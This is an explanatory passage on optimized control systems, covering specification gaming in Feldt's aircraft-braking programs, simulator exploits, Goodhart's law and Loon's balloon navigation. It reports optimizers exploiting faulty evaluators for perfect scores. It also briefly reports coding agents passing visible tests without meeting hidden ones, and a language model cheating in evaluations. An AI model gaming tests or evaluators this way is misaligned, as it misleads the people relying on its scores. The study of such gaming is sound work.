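# Control systems with specified objectives in aviation and finance, and the unexpected solutions they find

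## What is a specified-objective control system, and how can it surprise its designers?

A control system takes measurements and turns them into actions. An autopilot reads the airspeed and moves the elevator; a trading program reads prices and places orders. Traditionally, an engineer writes the rule that connects the two. In a specified-objective control system, the engineer instead chooses a number to maximize or minimize, sets some limits, and has a computer search for the rule that scores best. This is useful when people can recognize a good result more easily than they can say how to produce one, as is often true in flying aircraft and managing money. The drawback is that the search sometimes returns behavior that nobody foresaw. Some of these solutions are better than anything people had tried, but others are useless or dangerous.

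### The parts of the system

This number is called the objective, though different fields have other names for it. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats cost function, loss function and reward function as roughly equivalent, except that designers maximize a reward and minimize a cost or a loss. Researchers who breed programs by simulated evolution call it fitness, and in trading it is usually some version of profit. A constraint is a limit that the solution must stay within, such as a maximum force on an airframe or a maximum position in one stock. *Fundamentals of Optimization* (Rockafellar, 2007) defines an optimization problem as maximizing or minimizing a function over a set, which often represents the available choices. The constraints determine what is in the set, and the objective is the function used to rank it.

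The optimizer is the procedure that searches for the best-scoring solution. It may be a solver that works directly from equations, an evolutionary search that copies the better candidates with random changes, or a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It produces the controller, the rule that turns measurements into actions. The evaluator computes the score. It is usually a simulator for an aircraft and a test on past prices for a trading strategy. Few engineers would test thousands of half-finished controllers on a real aircraft, so during the search the optimizer typically interacts with the world only through the evaluator.

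When an engineer writes a controller by hand, every action comes from a line of code that somebody chose, but when an optimizer produces the controller, the designer chooses only the objective, the constraints and the evaluator, and the behavior follows from those. Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the simplified version given to the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). The designer can read the design specification line by line, but the ideal one exists only in somebody's head, and the revealed one appears only once the system is running.

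### A worked example: stopping an aircraft

Suppose an aircraft lands at 60 m/s, catches a cable, and has 300 m to stop. The designer worries about strain on the airframe and the pilot, so chooses minimizing peak deceleration as the objective. We ignore air resistance and rolling friction.

If the only objective is to minimize peak deceleration, the best controller never brakes. Its peak deceleration is zero, the lowest possible score, and the aircraft runs off the end at 60 m/s. The designer assumed the aircraft would stop but never specified it.

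Adding the 300 m limit as a constraint fixes this. To stop an aircraft from speed v, the deceleration summed over the distance traveled must equal v²/2, here 1,800 m²/s². Over 300 m, that averages 6 m/s², or about 0.6 g. The peak cannot be lower than the average, and it equals the average only if the deceleration is constant. The best controller therefore brakes evenly at 6 m/s² for ten seconds. To turn measurements into action, it divides the square of the current speed by twice the remaining distance at each moment and brakes at that rate.

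Suppose a fault in the evaluator makes the simulator record any force that would produce more than 1,000 m/s² as zero, and the simulated brakes can reach 1,200 m/s². A controller that applies full force at once stops the aircraft in 1.5 m, at more than 120 g. In reality that would wreck the aircraft and kill the pilot, but the simulator records a peak force of zero, so this controller scores better than the one that brakes evenly.

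| Controller | Stops in | Score on peak alone | Score with the 300 m limit | Same limit, faulty simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | never | 0 (best) | not allowed | not allowed |
| 6 m/s² throughout | 300 m | 6 | 6 (best) | 6 |
| 8 m/s² for the first 150 m, then 4 m/s² | 300 m | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Full force, 1,200 m/s² | 1.5 m | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 (best) |

The designer could also penalize overshooting instead of forbidding it. The textbook chapter *Optimization* calls this a soft constraint, a penalty added to the sum the optimizer minimizes. If every meter past 300 adds 0.005 to the score, the best controller brakes at 3 m/s² and stops after 600 m, because its total of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 is lower than the 6 of the controller that stops within 300 m. The search has worked correctly, but the designer has set the penalty too low. Stopping within 300 m gives the best score only if the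 penalty is at least 0.02 per meter.

### Three sources of surprise

The example contains all three ways such a system can surprise its designers. The objective or the constraints may omit something the designer wanted, as with the aircraft that never brakes. The evaluator may be wrong, as with the forces it records as zero. Or the solution may be sound but new to everyone. Braking evenly is a mild case of this, since a designer used to pressing a brake pedal hard and then easing off might have written the 8-then-4 rule by hand and never learned that its peak braking is a third higher.

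In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. They sorted the anecdotes into four groups, three of which match these causes: misspecified fitness functions, bugs that the search exposed, and valid solutions beyond what the experimenters expected. The fourth is resemblance to living things. They chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so it is good evidence that these things happen and of how they happen, but no evidence of how often.

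Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures made of blocks in the 1990s, encountered two of the causes in one project. He scored the creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, he got tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over, so he had to let each creature settle before scoring began. In finance, the same kind of omission could lead a program scored only on profit to manipulate prices. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, the problem was in the simulator. It computed motion in small steps, and at high speeds the errors added up, so creatures could swim unrealistically fast by twitching small body parts. A high score that depends on an error in the evaluator and would vanish in the real world is a simulator exploit. Robert Feldt's 1997 programs, evolved to brake aircraft on a carrier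 deck, benefited from a force calculation that failed much like the one in the example above.

Lehman and colleagues describe a sound solution that a robot's designers did not foresee. Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they had a program search in simulation for the fastest gait for each combination of foot-contact times. They assumed the robot could not walk without any of its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

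### Why a program can surprise its own author

An algorithm can surprise its designers even though people wrote every one of its unambiguous instructions. Lehman and colleagues explain this with a well-known result in theoretical computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The braking example is an exception, since a few lines of algebra are enough to solve it. Algebra is soon not enough when the problem includes a hook that bounces, a cable that stretches, aircraft of different weights and a controller with several hundred adjustable numbers. The designer can then know exactly how the search takes each step and still have to run it to learn the result.

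This difficulty is easy to underestimate in hindsight, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Lehman and colleagues ask their readers to allow for that. It now seems obvious that the aircraft never brakes if nothing in the score requires it to stop, but people do not usually write down a requirement as basic as stopping, which is the cable's purpose. Experts are just as prone to this omission, because so much of what they know seems too obvious to them to mention. One evolutionary search for a lens system found a design that met every formal requirement and outperformed earlier optimized ones by a factor of two, but included a lens more than 20 meters thick.

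### Wiener's warning, specification gaming and Goodhart's law

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem long before most of these experiments. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He cited a checkers program that learned from its past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He then warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt must first make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

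Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a military machine that would have to learn from a war game, because it could not learn from real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Speed was also central to his warning. People can correct a slow machine that has the wrong purpose, but correction is harder in systems as fast as a landing aircraft or an electronic market.

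The present-day term is specification gaming. Krakovna (2018), in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a public list of cases, defined it as producing a solution that literally satisfies the stated objective but fails to solve the problem as the designer intended. She kept the term for clear hacks, not solutions that are just not very good. By 2020 the list had about 60 examples. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, include simulator exploits because they regard a simulator bug as another false assumption in the task as the designer set it. They also point out that the same ingenuity is welcome when the specification is right, as when the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts with Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol.

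They concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart, which is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one. Exploits and discoveries can both first appear as scores that look too good. When Babak Hodjat's evolutionary system produced a program with apparently too few rules to do its job, his team expected to find a fault in the scoring, but the program passed when they tested it on every possible case. Few controllers for aircraft or markets can be tested that completely.

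Goodhart's law is an older and broader idea that applies to people as well as programs. It is usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made popular.

Goodhart's law, as worded, is too strong. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and work out what happens to G as a search raises M. If goal and error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, G keeps rising too. For example, if the error is independent of the goal and the goal has four times its variance, each extra point of M brings about 0.8 of a point of G on average. In another case they analyze, huge errors are far more common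 than huge values of the goal, and the largest errors go with the lowest values of the goal. Raising M then drives G toward zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already proved that the result depends on how often the error takes extreme values. The faulty braking simulator is dangerous for a similar reason, because it is right about every ordinary stop but enormously wrong about a few violent ones, and the best scores are among those few.

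### When stronger search makes things worse

A weak optimizer that tries only ordinary stops will never reach the rare cases where the score is wrong. A stronger one tries more possibilities, including those cases, and keeps whatever scores best. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning: if the objective is even slightly misspecified, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, and the poorer one may come closer to what the designer meant.

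This holds only where the score differs from what the designers intended. With the distance limit in place and a correct simulator, more search only brings the braking closer to an even 6 m/s². *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports this condition with a geometrical analysis, which finds that the harm does not always occur, is smaller when the stated reward is close to the true one, and becomes more likely with more optimization pressure.

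Some systems can read a description of their task as well as optimize a score. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents (language models that write and revise software) 30 programming tasks with visible tests, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. More search did not reliably close the gap between the two pass rates, and the largest gaps often widened. But stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a better grasp of what the written description and the tests were meant to achieve. A numerical optimizer that adjusts a braking controller has only the score to go by. Greater capability has not ended gaming among language models, however. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the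 same agent software.

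## What did the evolved aircraft-braking programs do?

The worked example of a landing aircraft simplifies a real experiment. In the late 1990s Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, used simulated evolution to write programs that stop aircraft with a cable. Lehman and colleagues recount how some of these programs broke the simulator and earned perfect scores for enormous braking forces. Feldt's own papers describe a less dramatic and probably more useful result, in which the programs brake most aircraft correctly but fail on a few particular kinds. Those failures drew his attention to weak points in the requirements.

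### Breeding a program

Genetic programming is evolutionary search in which every candidate is a computer program. John Koza introduced it in 1992. The designer chooses the building blocks, such as measurements, constants and arithmetic operations, and the computer assembles them at random into a first population of programs. Most are useless. The computer runs each program on test problems, scores it, and picks the better programs more often as parents. It makes the next generation by swapping pieces between parents and changing a few pieces at random, then repeats the process.

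The programs are usually trees. For example, the tree for "speed times speed, divided by the distance left" has a division at the top, a multiplication on one branch and the distance on the other. Swapping a branch between two trees always gives another tree the computer can run, though not necessarily a sensible one. Feldt's finished programs had between 17 and 459 elements, and the longer programs were no more reliable than the shorter ones.

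Some safety-critical systems run several versions of their software and take a majority vote, so that the others can outvote a version that makes a mistake. But hiring several teams is expensive, and programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, proposed evolving the versions instead. He ran each of 16 combinations of settings five times, which produced 80 programs in five days without human intervention. Each run kept a population of 1,000 programs for 200 generations and tested each program on 25 simulated aircraft, for a total of up to five million simulated stops.

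### The braking task

Each program controls a runway arresting system whose requirements come from a US Air Force specification. An aircraft hooks a cable, which pulls tape off two drums, and brakes on the drums slow the aircraft. Each time another 10 m of cable runs out, the program sets the brake pressure for the next 10 m. If the aircraft uses the full length, the program sets the pressure little more than 30 times, and at 100 m/s the settings are a tenth of a second apart. The program receives the length of cable already out, the drum's rotation speed, and a few quantities derived from these and the time. Aircraft arrive at 30 to 100 m/s with masses from 4,000 to 25,000 kg, but the program does not receive the mass.

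The aircraft must stop within 335 m, the force in the cable or tape must not exceed 360 kN, and the deceleration must not put more than 2.8 g on the pilot. The force on the hook must also stay below what the airframe can bear, which the specification lists for several masses and speeds. Within these four limits, the aircraft should stop as close as possible to a target distance. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998), which reports on a later experiment with the same system, gives this distance as 275 m.

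Feldt turned the limits into penalties. A program that let an aircraft run past 335 m received 80% of the maximum penalty for overrunning, plus up to 20% more depending on how fast the aircraft was still moving at that point. Without the speed-dependent part, a program that let the aircraft pass the limit at 2 m/s would score the same as one that never braked, and evolution could not favor it. In half of the settings, Feldt also added a small penalty for stopping away from the target. He set penalties for the other three criteria in a similar way and summed all four across every aircraft, so a perfect program would score zero.

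### Why the task is hard

The task is difficult because the aircraft vary in mass and speed. The system must handle up to 8.81 × 10⁷ joules of kinetic energy, which is the energy of a 25,000 kg aircraft at about 84 m/s or a 17,620 kg aircraft at 100 m/s. Dividing the energy by the stopping distance gives the average force needed to stop the aircraft.

| Aircraft | Energy | Average force to stop in 335 m | Force that puts 2.8 g on the pilot |
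|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 kg at 30 m/s | 1.8 MJ | 5 kN | 110 kN |
| 4,000 kg at 100 m/s | 20 MJ | 60 kN | 110 kN |
| 17,620 kg at 100 m/s | 88.1 MJ | 263 kN | 484 kN |
| 25,000 kg at 84 m/s | 88.1 MJ | 263 kN | 687 kN |

No single braking force works for all the aircraft. A force of 263 kN is barely enough to stop the two heavy aircraft, but it would slow a 4,000 kg aircraft at about 6.7 g, more than twice the pilot's limit. The light aircraft can take 110 kN, but that force would let the heavy ones run off the end.

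A good program therefore has to work out the mass, and it can do so only from how the aircraft responds to the brakes. Two aircraft arriving at 100 m/s, one of 4,000 kg and the other of 17,620 kg, look identical to the program until it brakes. After 10 m at 100 kN, the light one has slowed by about 2.5 m/s and the heavy one by 0.6 m/s, so a program that compares the speed before and after can tell them apart. Braking gently at first only slightly increases the force needed later. If the heavy aircraft spends its first 10 m at 110 kN, it needs about 268 kN over the rest of the distance instead of 263 kN. A solution therefore seems to exist if only the distance and pilot limits are considered, but it is hard to evolve a program that tests the brakes before using them fully.

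### The exploit

According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately. They stopped even heavy bombers efficiently, which made him suspicious. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary algorithm. The fault was in the simulator's calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable. A large enough force caused an overflow, a number too big for the computer to store. Lehman and colleagues write that such numbers "roll-over" to zero, so the simulator sometimes recorded zero force. This meant no strain on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, and therefore a perfect score.

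Violent braking then scores better than careful braking, as in the worked example. Feldt's scoring would have made the advantage large, because three of his four criteria set upper limits on a force or deceleration, and a recorded force of zero removes all three penalties.

The explanation is puzzling because not all numbers in computers roll over. Integers can roll over like an old car's odometer. An 8-bit counter at 255 goes back to 0 when the computer adds one, and a 32-bit integer typically jumps from about plus 2.1 billion to about minus 2.1 billion. But programs that simulate physics mostly use floating-point numbers, which store a number as digits and an exponent. Under the usual standard, which Java follows, a floating-point result that is too large becomes a special value, infinity. Infinity is greater than 360 kN, so a simulator that compared the two would have given the program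 the maximum penalty.

Feldt's papers do not print the force calculation, so it is unclear which kind of number was involved. They state that the evolved programs could use floating-point numbers and that the simulator came from an older one written in C. The possible explanations below are inferred. If the simulator held the force or the brake pressure as an integer at some stage, an enormous value could have wrapped around to a small or negative one, and either would pass an upper limit. If everything was floating-point, dividing another number by an infinity could still have produced zero. An infinity could also have become "not a number", the value computers give for operations such as infinity minus infinity. Any test of whether "not a number" is greater than something is false, so a check for excessive force would not detect a problem.

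The programs could have reached infinity without difficulty. In half of the settings in the published experiment, they could use the exponential function. Applying it once to 7 gives about 1,097, and applying it again gives a number far beyond 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, roughly the largest value a double-precision number can hold. A real brake has a maximum pressure, and a simulator that enforced one would have prevented this.

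The account also leaves out how the aircraft stopped. An aircraft with no force acting on it does not slow down, so it should run past 335 m and incur the overrun penalty. For a perfect score, the simulated aircraft had to stop while the recorded forces stayed low. Perhaps the simulator calculated motion and stress separately, as in the worked example, or perhaps it calculated the force as zero in some time steps and enormous in others. The word "sometimes" in the account would fit either explanation.

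### What Feldt published

Feldt co-wrote the collection, so the anecdote is a first-hand account, but it appeared about twenty years after the event and includes no code, scores or forces. Feldt does not mention the overflow in his 1998 paper, his 1999 paper on the same programs, or the overview of his work that opens his 2002 doctoral thesis. The 1998 paper refers readers to a longer technical report for details, *An Experiment on Using Genetic Programming to Generate Multiple Software Variants* (Feldt, 1998). The report's abstract covers only the differences between the evolved programs. If Feldt described the fault in writing at the time, the description is most likely in the body of that report.

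The published programs also failed often. Feldt took the best program from each of the 80 runs and tested it on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. On average, the programs failed on about 1,299 of them, or 13%. The best failed on 392 and the worst on 3,609. In his 2002 thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, Feldt concluded that the task had proved too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. This is hard to reconcile with near-perfect solutions appearing almost at once, unless he had corrected the simulator in between. The dates allow for this, since Lehman and colleagues place the overflow in 1997 and the first papers came out in 1998. Most likely, he found the fault while building the system, fixed it, and then ran the published experiment, though no source states this directly.

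In the 1998 paper, Feldt warns that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because it judges every program, which makes it "a single point of failure". He may have had the overflow in mind, but he could have reached the same conclusion without it. He compares the simulator to the written specification that human teams share, and an error in that specification would mislead every team.

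The warning undercuts the purpose of the experiment, because voting protects against mistakes that only some versions make. If evolution rewards programs for exploiting a simulator fault, most versions could come to depend on it and would then outvote any program that brakes properly. Testing on 10,000 cases instead of 25 would not necessarily reveal the problem, because the same simulator computed the results. Even without such a fault, Feldt's best programs tended to fail on the same aircraft. He tested voting in all 120 possible trios of the ten best programs. In 41 of these trios, the vote failed less often than the best member did alone. The largest improvement reduced the failures from 559 to 444, still more than the 392 of the best single program.

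The story has also changed in the retelling. Lehman and colleagues set it on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's papers describe a runway, and the stopping distance of 335 m is about the full length of the largest carriers. They mention heavy bombers, although the published limit of 25,000 kg is well below the weight of a modern one. In their heading, they describe the overflow as landing an airplane, but the programs took over only after a simulated aircraft had caught the cable. These discrepancies don't make the exploit less plausible. Simulator exploits are fairly common in the same collection, and Feldt was in a position to correct the account. However, the account is stronger evidence that the programs found such an exploit than it is for the details.

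### Failures that pointed to the requirements

Feldt put the programs to a different use in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999). He now had 400 of them, from 25 runs of each of the 16 settings. He counted how many programs failed each of the 10,000 test cases and plotted the results on a map with mass on one axis and speed on the other. The map showed three dark areas, whereas random failures would have made it an even gray.

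One dark area was where light aircraft arrived at high speed. There the programs usually broke the 2.8 g limit, though often only slightly. Feldt thought they probably didn't measure the aircraft's mass properly or didn't use it. This fits the arithmetic above, since a program that cannot distinguish a light aircraft from a heavy one will brake both in the same way. Another dark area was where aircraft were both heavy and fast. There the programs either overran the runway, which can happen when a program brakes too gently at first, or put too much force on the hook.

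The third area was a row of separate, evenly spaced clusters in the middle of the map, where the programs broke the hook-force limit. The clusters came from the way the requirement was written, not from the physics of braking. The Air Force specification gives the maximum hook force only for certain combinations of mass and speed, and each cluster lay just below one of these points, among slightly lighter and slower aircraft. Feldt explains that these aircraft have the most energy for the hook force they are allowed. Apparently each listed limit covered a whole block of aircraft, up to the mass and speed at the listed point. An aircraft at the top of its block therefore had the same limit as one at the bottom but much more energy to lose, while a slightly heavier or faster one fell into the next block and had a new limit.

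An airframe does not suddenly become stronger when the aircraft weighs one kilogram more. Feldt suggested asking the client whether they wanted limits at isolated points or whether a formula that varied smoothly with mass and speed would be better. An engineer could have noticed the problem by reading the specification closely, though it was easy to overlook because a table of limits looks reasonable. The map showed where the limits made the job harder and by how much.

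Feldt also found that some programs did better at limiting the pilot's deceleration but worse at preventing overruns, while others did the opposite. He took this as a sign of a fundamental trade-off between the two requirements and suggested letting the client choose. If stopping heavy aircraft mattered most, a slightly higher deceleration limit might make the controller easier and cheaper to design. Or the client might know that light aircraft never arrive fast enough to create the difficult cases.

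The arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that the trade-off is fundamental. A 4,000 kg aircraft at 100 m/s needs an average of only about 1.5 g to stop within 335 m, well below 2.8 g. The conflict arises when a program cannot tell which aircraft it has caught. Feldt's programs had no memory in which to store earlier measurements, and he noted that the map showed only how hard the task was for programs of that kind. Giving them a memory might have changed the map. A client who relaxed the pilot's limit because of the map could have been making up for a shortcoming of the search.

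His third suggestion was that the cable might be stronger than necessary, since none of the 400 programs ever exceeded the 360 kN limit, and that a weaker one might be cheaper. The geometry may partly explain why the limit was never exceeded. The cable runs to two drums, and if they share the load equally, a pull of 263 kN on the aircraft puts roughly half of that on each side once the cable has run well out. A faulty check could also explain the result. Nothing in the paper suggests there was one, but after an overflow that recorded enormous forces as zero, it would be sensible to test the force calculation before ordering a thinner cable.

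### From braking aircraft to finding faults

Feldt proposed that developers do this kind of exploration early in a project, because mistakes in requirements take much less work to fix before the system is built. They would write the requirements as a scoring function, evolve a few hundred programs and look at where these failed. They could then change a requirement, run the search again and see whether the difficult areas moved. They could discard the programs afterwards.

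Feldt acknowledged several obstacles. The braking task has only two inputs, mass and speed, so its failures can be plotted on a two-dimensional map, whereas most real systems have too many inputs for that. He had a simulator ready to use, which most projects lack early on. He had also designed the experiment to produce different programs, and had not tested the effect of varying the requirements. The most serious question, which he left open, is whether evolved programs have trouble with the same things as programs written by people. If they do not, the map shows the limitations of genetic programming and little about the braking task.

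By the time of his thesis, he had largely given up on his original idea of putting the evolved programs into service. They failed in ways that were too similar, and they were very hard to read. He doubted that people would trust software they did not understand, though he conceded that people do so every day, usually because somebody else understands it.

The thesis instead uses evolutionary search for testing. Feldt built a tool called WiseR that searches for inputs on which a program behaves in a new way and shows them to the developer, who decides whether the behavior is right. He demonstrated it on a short routine meant to find the largest item in a list, in which he had planted an error that made the routine ignore the last item. The search found a two-item list that exposed the error. It also tried an empty list, for which the specification had no sensible answer, so the developer had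 to correct the specification as well as the program. The demonstration was small, and Feldt did not compare the tool with trying random inputs, which might have found both problems just as quickly.

Lehman and colleagues credit the overflow in the braking experiment with leading to ideas about using evolution to find bugs and clarify requirements. They describe the resulting papers as important early contributions to what became search-based software engineering.

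## What have other flight controllers found that nobody expected?

Feldt's braking programs got perfect scores because the simulator was faulty, but other optimizers have surprised flight engineers with solutions that worked in flight. One of the earliest, found by calculation, was for a fighter to dive partway through its climb so that it would reach high altitude sooner.

### The climb that includes a dive

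In 1952, engineers at Hughes Aircraft had to tell a range-safety officer how far a missile could glide if its guidance failed after the motor burned out. The standard rule for gliders is to fly at the angle that gives the most lift for the drag. Under that rule, this missile would have climbed steeply and flown a loop. One of the engineers, Richard Edwards, restated the question as an optimization problem, but the best analog computers of the time could not solve it.

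His colleague Arthur Bryson returned to such problems with digital computers while teaching at Harvard and consulting for Raytheon. *A Steepest-Ascent Method for Solving Optimum Programming Problems* (Bryson and Denham, 1962) describes a procedure that starts with a guess at the controls for the whole flight. The computer simulates that flight, then works backward from the end to find how a small change at each moment would affect the result. It adjusts the controls in the direction that helps most and repeats the process until the result stops improving.

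One example was finding the fastest climb for a supersonic interceptor, with constraints that included its final height and speed. According to Bryson's profile at the National Academy of Sciences, the aircraft was the F-4 and the target was Mach 1 at 20 km. On the computed path, the aircraft climbs at just under the speed of sound, dives to exceed it, accelerates further, and then pulls up steeply to the target.

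The dive makes sense if one counts energy instead of height. An aircraft's total energy, divided by its weight, is

E = h + v²/2g

where h is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. Only the engine can raise E, and it does so at a rate of (thrust − drag) × v / weight. A dive or a pull-up leaves E almost unchanged and moves energy between height and speed. For example, an aircraft at 9,000 m and Mach 0.9 that dives 2,000 m, with thrust just balancing drag, speeds up from 273 to 337 m/s and reaches about Mach 1.08.

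Drag rises sharply near Mach 1 and leaves little thrust to spare, so accelerating through that region in level flight is slow. The dive uses gravity to get through it quickly. Past that region, the aircraft gains energy faster, partly because v is larger, and it can convert the speed back into height at the end. An aircraft at 12 km and 494 m/s has the same total energy as it would at 20 km and Mach 1.

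The usual climb calculations could not have produced this path because, as Ong (1986) explains, they leave out acceleration, which is too large to ignore in a supersonic aircraft. Bryson and Denham's model tracked speed, flight-path angle, height and mass together. But Ong also notes that Rutowski had already applied an energy method to the fastest climb, so the dive probably surprised pilots more than specialists in aircraft performance.

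Two Navy pilots flew the computed path at Patuxent River in January 1962. They took 338 seconds against a prediction of 332, an error of less than 2%. This is good evidence that the path relied on a real property of the aircraft and not a fault in the computer's model. The pilots' superiors reprimanded them, and neither Harvard nor Raytheon received more research money for the work.

Accounts of the date differ. AIAA (2024), the American professional society for aerospace, lists the dive among Bryson's achievements at Hughes, where he worked from 1950 to 1953. Bryson recalled that Denham solved the problem at Raytheon in 1961, which fits better with the published paper and the need for a digital computer.

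### Loon's balloons

Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, flew balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet service. The balloons had no propellers. Each had a solar-powered pump that added air to make it heavier or released air to make it lighter, and the navigation system looked for a height at which the wind blew in a useful direction. Candido (2019), one of the engineers, describes several maneuvers that surprised the team in *1 Million Hours of Stratospheric Flight*. The engineers had programmed the system to navigate efficiently but had not prescribed any of these maneuvers.

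Human operators tended to choose the straightest path on the map. The system sometimes made a balloon zigzag and almost reverse course, much as a sailor tacks into the wind. This looked so wrong to the engineers that they overrode it by hand. The first balloon they allowed to finish the maneuver set a time record for the trip from Puerto Rico to Peru.

In late 2017, when Loon was serving Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, Candido noticed four balloons circling over empty ocean to the south. He suspected a configuration error, but the forecasts showed the wind would soon change and carry them straight back, faster than the usual loop through South America. The balloons did get back sooner, and Loon later added algorithms to encourage this kind of waiting.

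The engineers had overridden the first zigzags, so they couldn't see whether the maneuver worked. Loon could let a later balloon continue because a bad route would mean losing only hours or days of service.

All these maneuvers came from a conventional system that engineers had designed and tuned over many years. Loon and Google then used reinforcement learning to train a neural network for station-keeping, which means holding a balloon near one place. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) measures success by the fraction of time the balloon spends within 50 km of a ground station.

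Planning for this measure is hard, even though each decision is only whether to rise, sink or stay put, because 960 decisions allow 3⁹⁶⁰ possible sequences, a number with about 459 digits, and the winds are uncertain. Candido (2020) reports in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the network trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Loon wrapped it in a safety layer, a form of run-time assurance. According to Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020), the researchers also added random noise to the wind data to expose the network to a range of possible conditions. This would make it harder for a controller to score well by relying on a particular forecast error.

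StationSeeker, the conventional controller, steered the balloon straight for the center of the circle, often overshot, and had to turn back. The learned controller aimed for the center less often, kept the balloon near the edge when that kept it inside for longer, and used less power. It also learned to descend in the afternoon. Pumping in air to descend takes electricity, which is plentiful while the sun is up, and a balloon that is already low can rise at night by releasing air.

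In 2019, Candido admired the figure 8s that balloons flew over a target and was glad he had never programmed them to circle. A year later, he explained that the figure 8 arises when a balloon rushes toward its target and flies past. The figure 8 was better than the circle the engineers had imagined, but a controller that planned further ahead needed it less.

The flight evidence comes from two tests. In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller over Peru and another nearby with StationSeeker. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. Because one pair of balloons is weak evidence, Loon then ran a 39-day test over the Pacific, which Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) describe in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*. Over nearly 3,000 flight hours, the learned controller kept balloons in range more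 often than StationSeeker while using less power. Loon later put the learned controller into regular service.

AI Business quotes larger-sounding figures from the same paper, with the learned controller within range 55.1% of the time and StationSeeker 40.5%, a difference of about 3.5 hours a day. These are probably averages over simulated flights, since Loon had chosen the Pacific site because StationSeeker performed superbly there, which is hard to reconcile with 40.5%. The site also favors station-keeping because tropical winds blow in different directions at different heights more reliably than winds elsewhere, so the learned controller might do less well at other latitudes.

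Loon's measure also doesn't quite match its purpose. A balloon 49 km from the station scores as well as one directly overhead, though Candido says that staying closer gives people more stable service. Staying near the edge therefore satisfies the measure and is a good way to save power, but it may not give the best service to someone with a phone at the center.

*High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a planner that outperformed Loon's learned controller in simulation. The planner uses a mathematical model of the balloon to improve its planned commands, and it replans as the flight proceeds. It kept the balloon within range for 24% more time than the learned controller did, or 1.8 extra hours a day. Those two figures imply that the learned controller was in range only about 31% of the time, so the test conditions must have differed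 from those that produced the 55.1% figure. The comparison suggests that the learned controller's gain over StationSeeker came partly from better planning, which methods other than reinforcement learning can also provide.

### Controllers that score well and fly badly

Candido had expected a learned controller to fly more roughly than a hand-designed one, but found it smoother. Limited power probably helped, because a balloon that pumps constantly has no power left for the night. Many learned controllers have no such constraint. If the reward depends only on how closely an aircraft follows its commanded attitude, the controller can use the motors and control surfaces violently without penalty.

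The control theorist A. T. Fuller found an extreme case around 1960. Suppose a controller can push an object left or right with a limited force, and its only objective is to minimize the squared distance from a target, summed over time. The best controller always pushes at full force and keeps reversing direction. Each interval between reversals is about a quarter as long as the one before, so if the first lasts a second, infinitely many reversals fit into about 1.3 seconds. No real motor can do this, but the objective doesn't penalize reversals.

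Learning algorithms tend toward the same extreme commands. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) restricted controllers to the largest or smallest value of each command. These controllers matched the best results on several standard simulated tasks, which means that gentler commands earned little extra reward on those tasks.

Sensor noise causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose that at each time step a random disturbance of typical size 1 pushes an aircraft off course, and the sensor makes a random error of the same size. The controller corrects a fixed fraction k of the deviation it measures. The average squared tracking error is then (1 + k²)/(2k − k²), which is lowest when k is about 0.62. A controller that minimizes this error therefore responds strongly to every reading, including the part that is only noise.

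Now suppose the designer adds a penalty on the squared change between one command and the next. The best k depends on the weight of that penalty:

| Weight of the penalty | Best k | Average squared tracking error | Average squared change of command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.95 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 3.09 | 0.12 |

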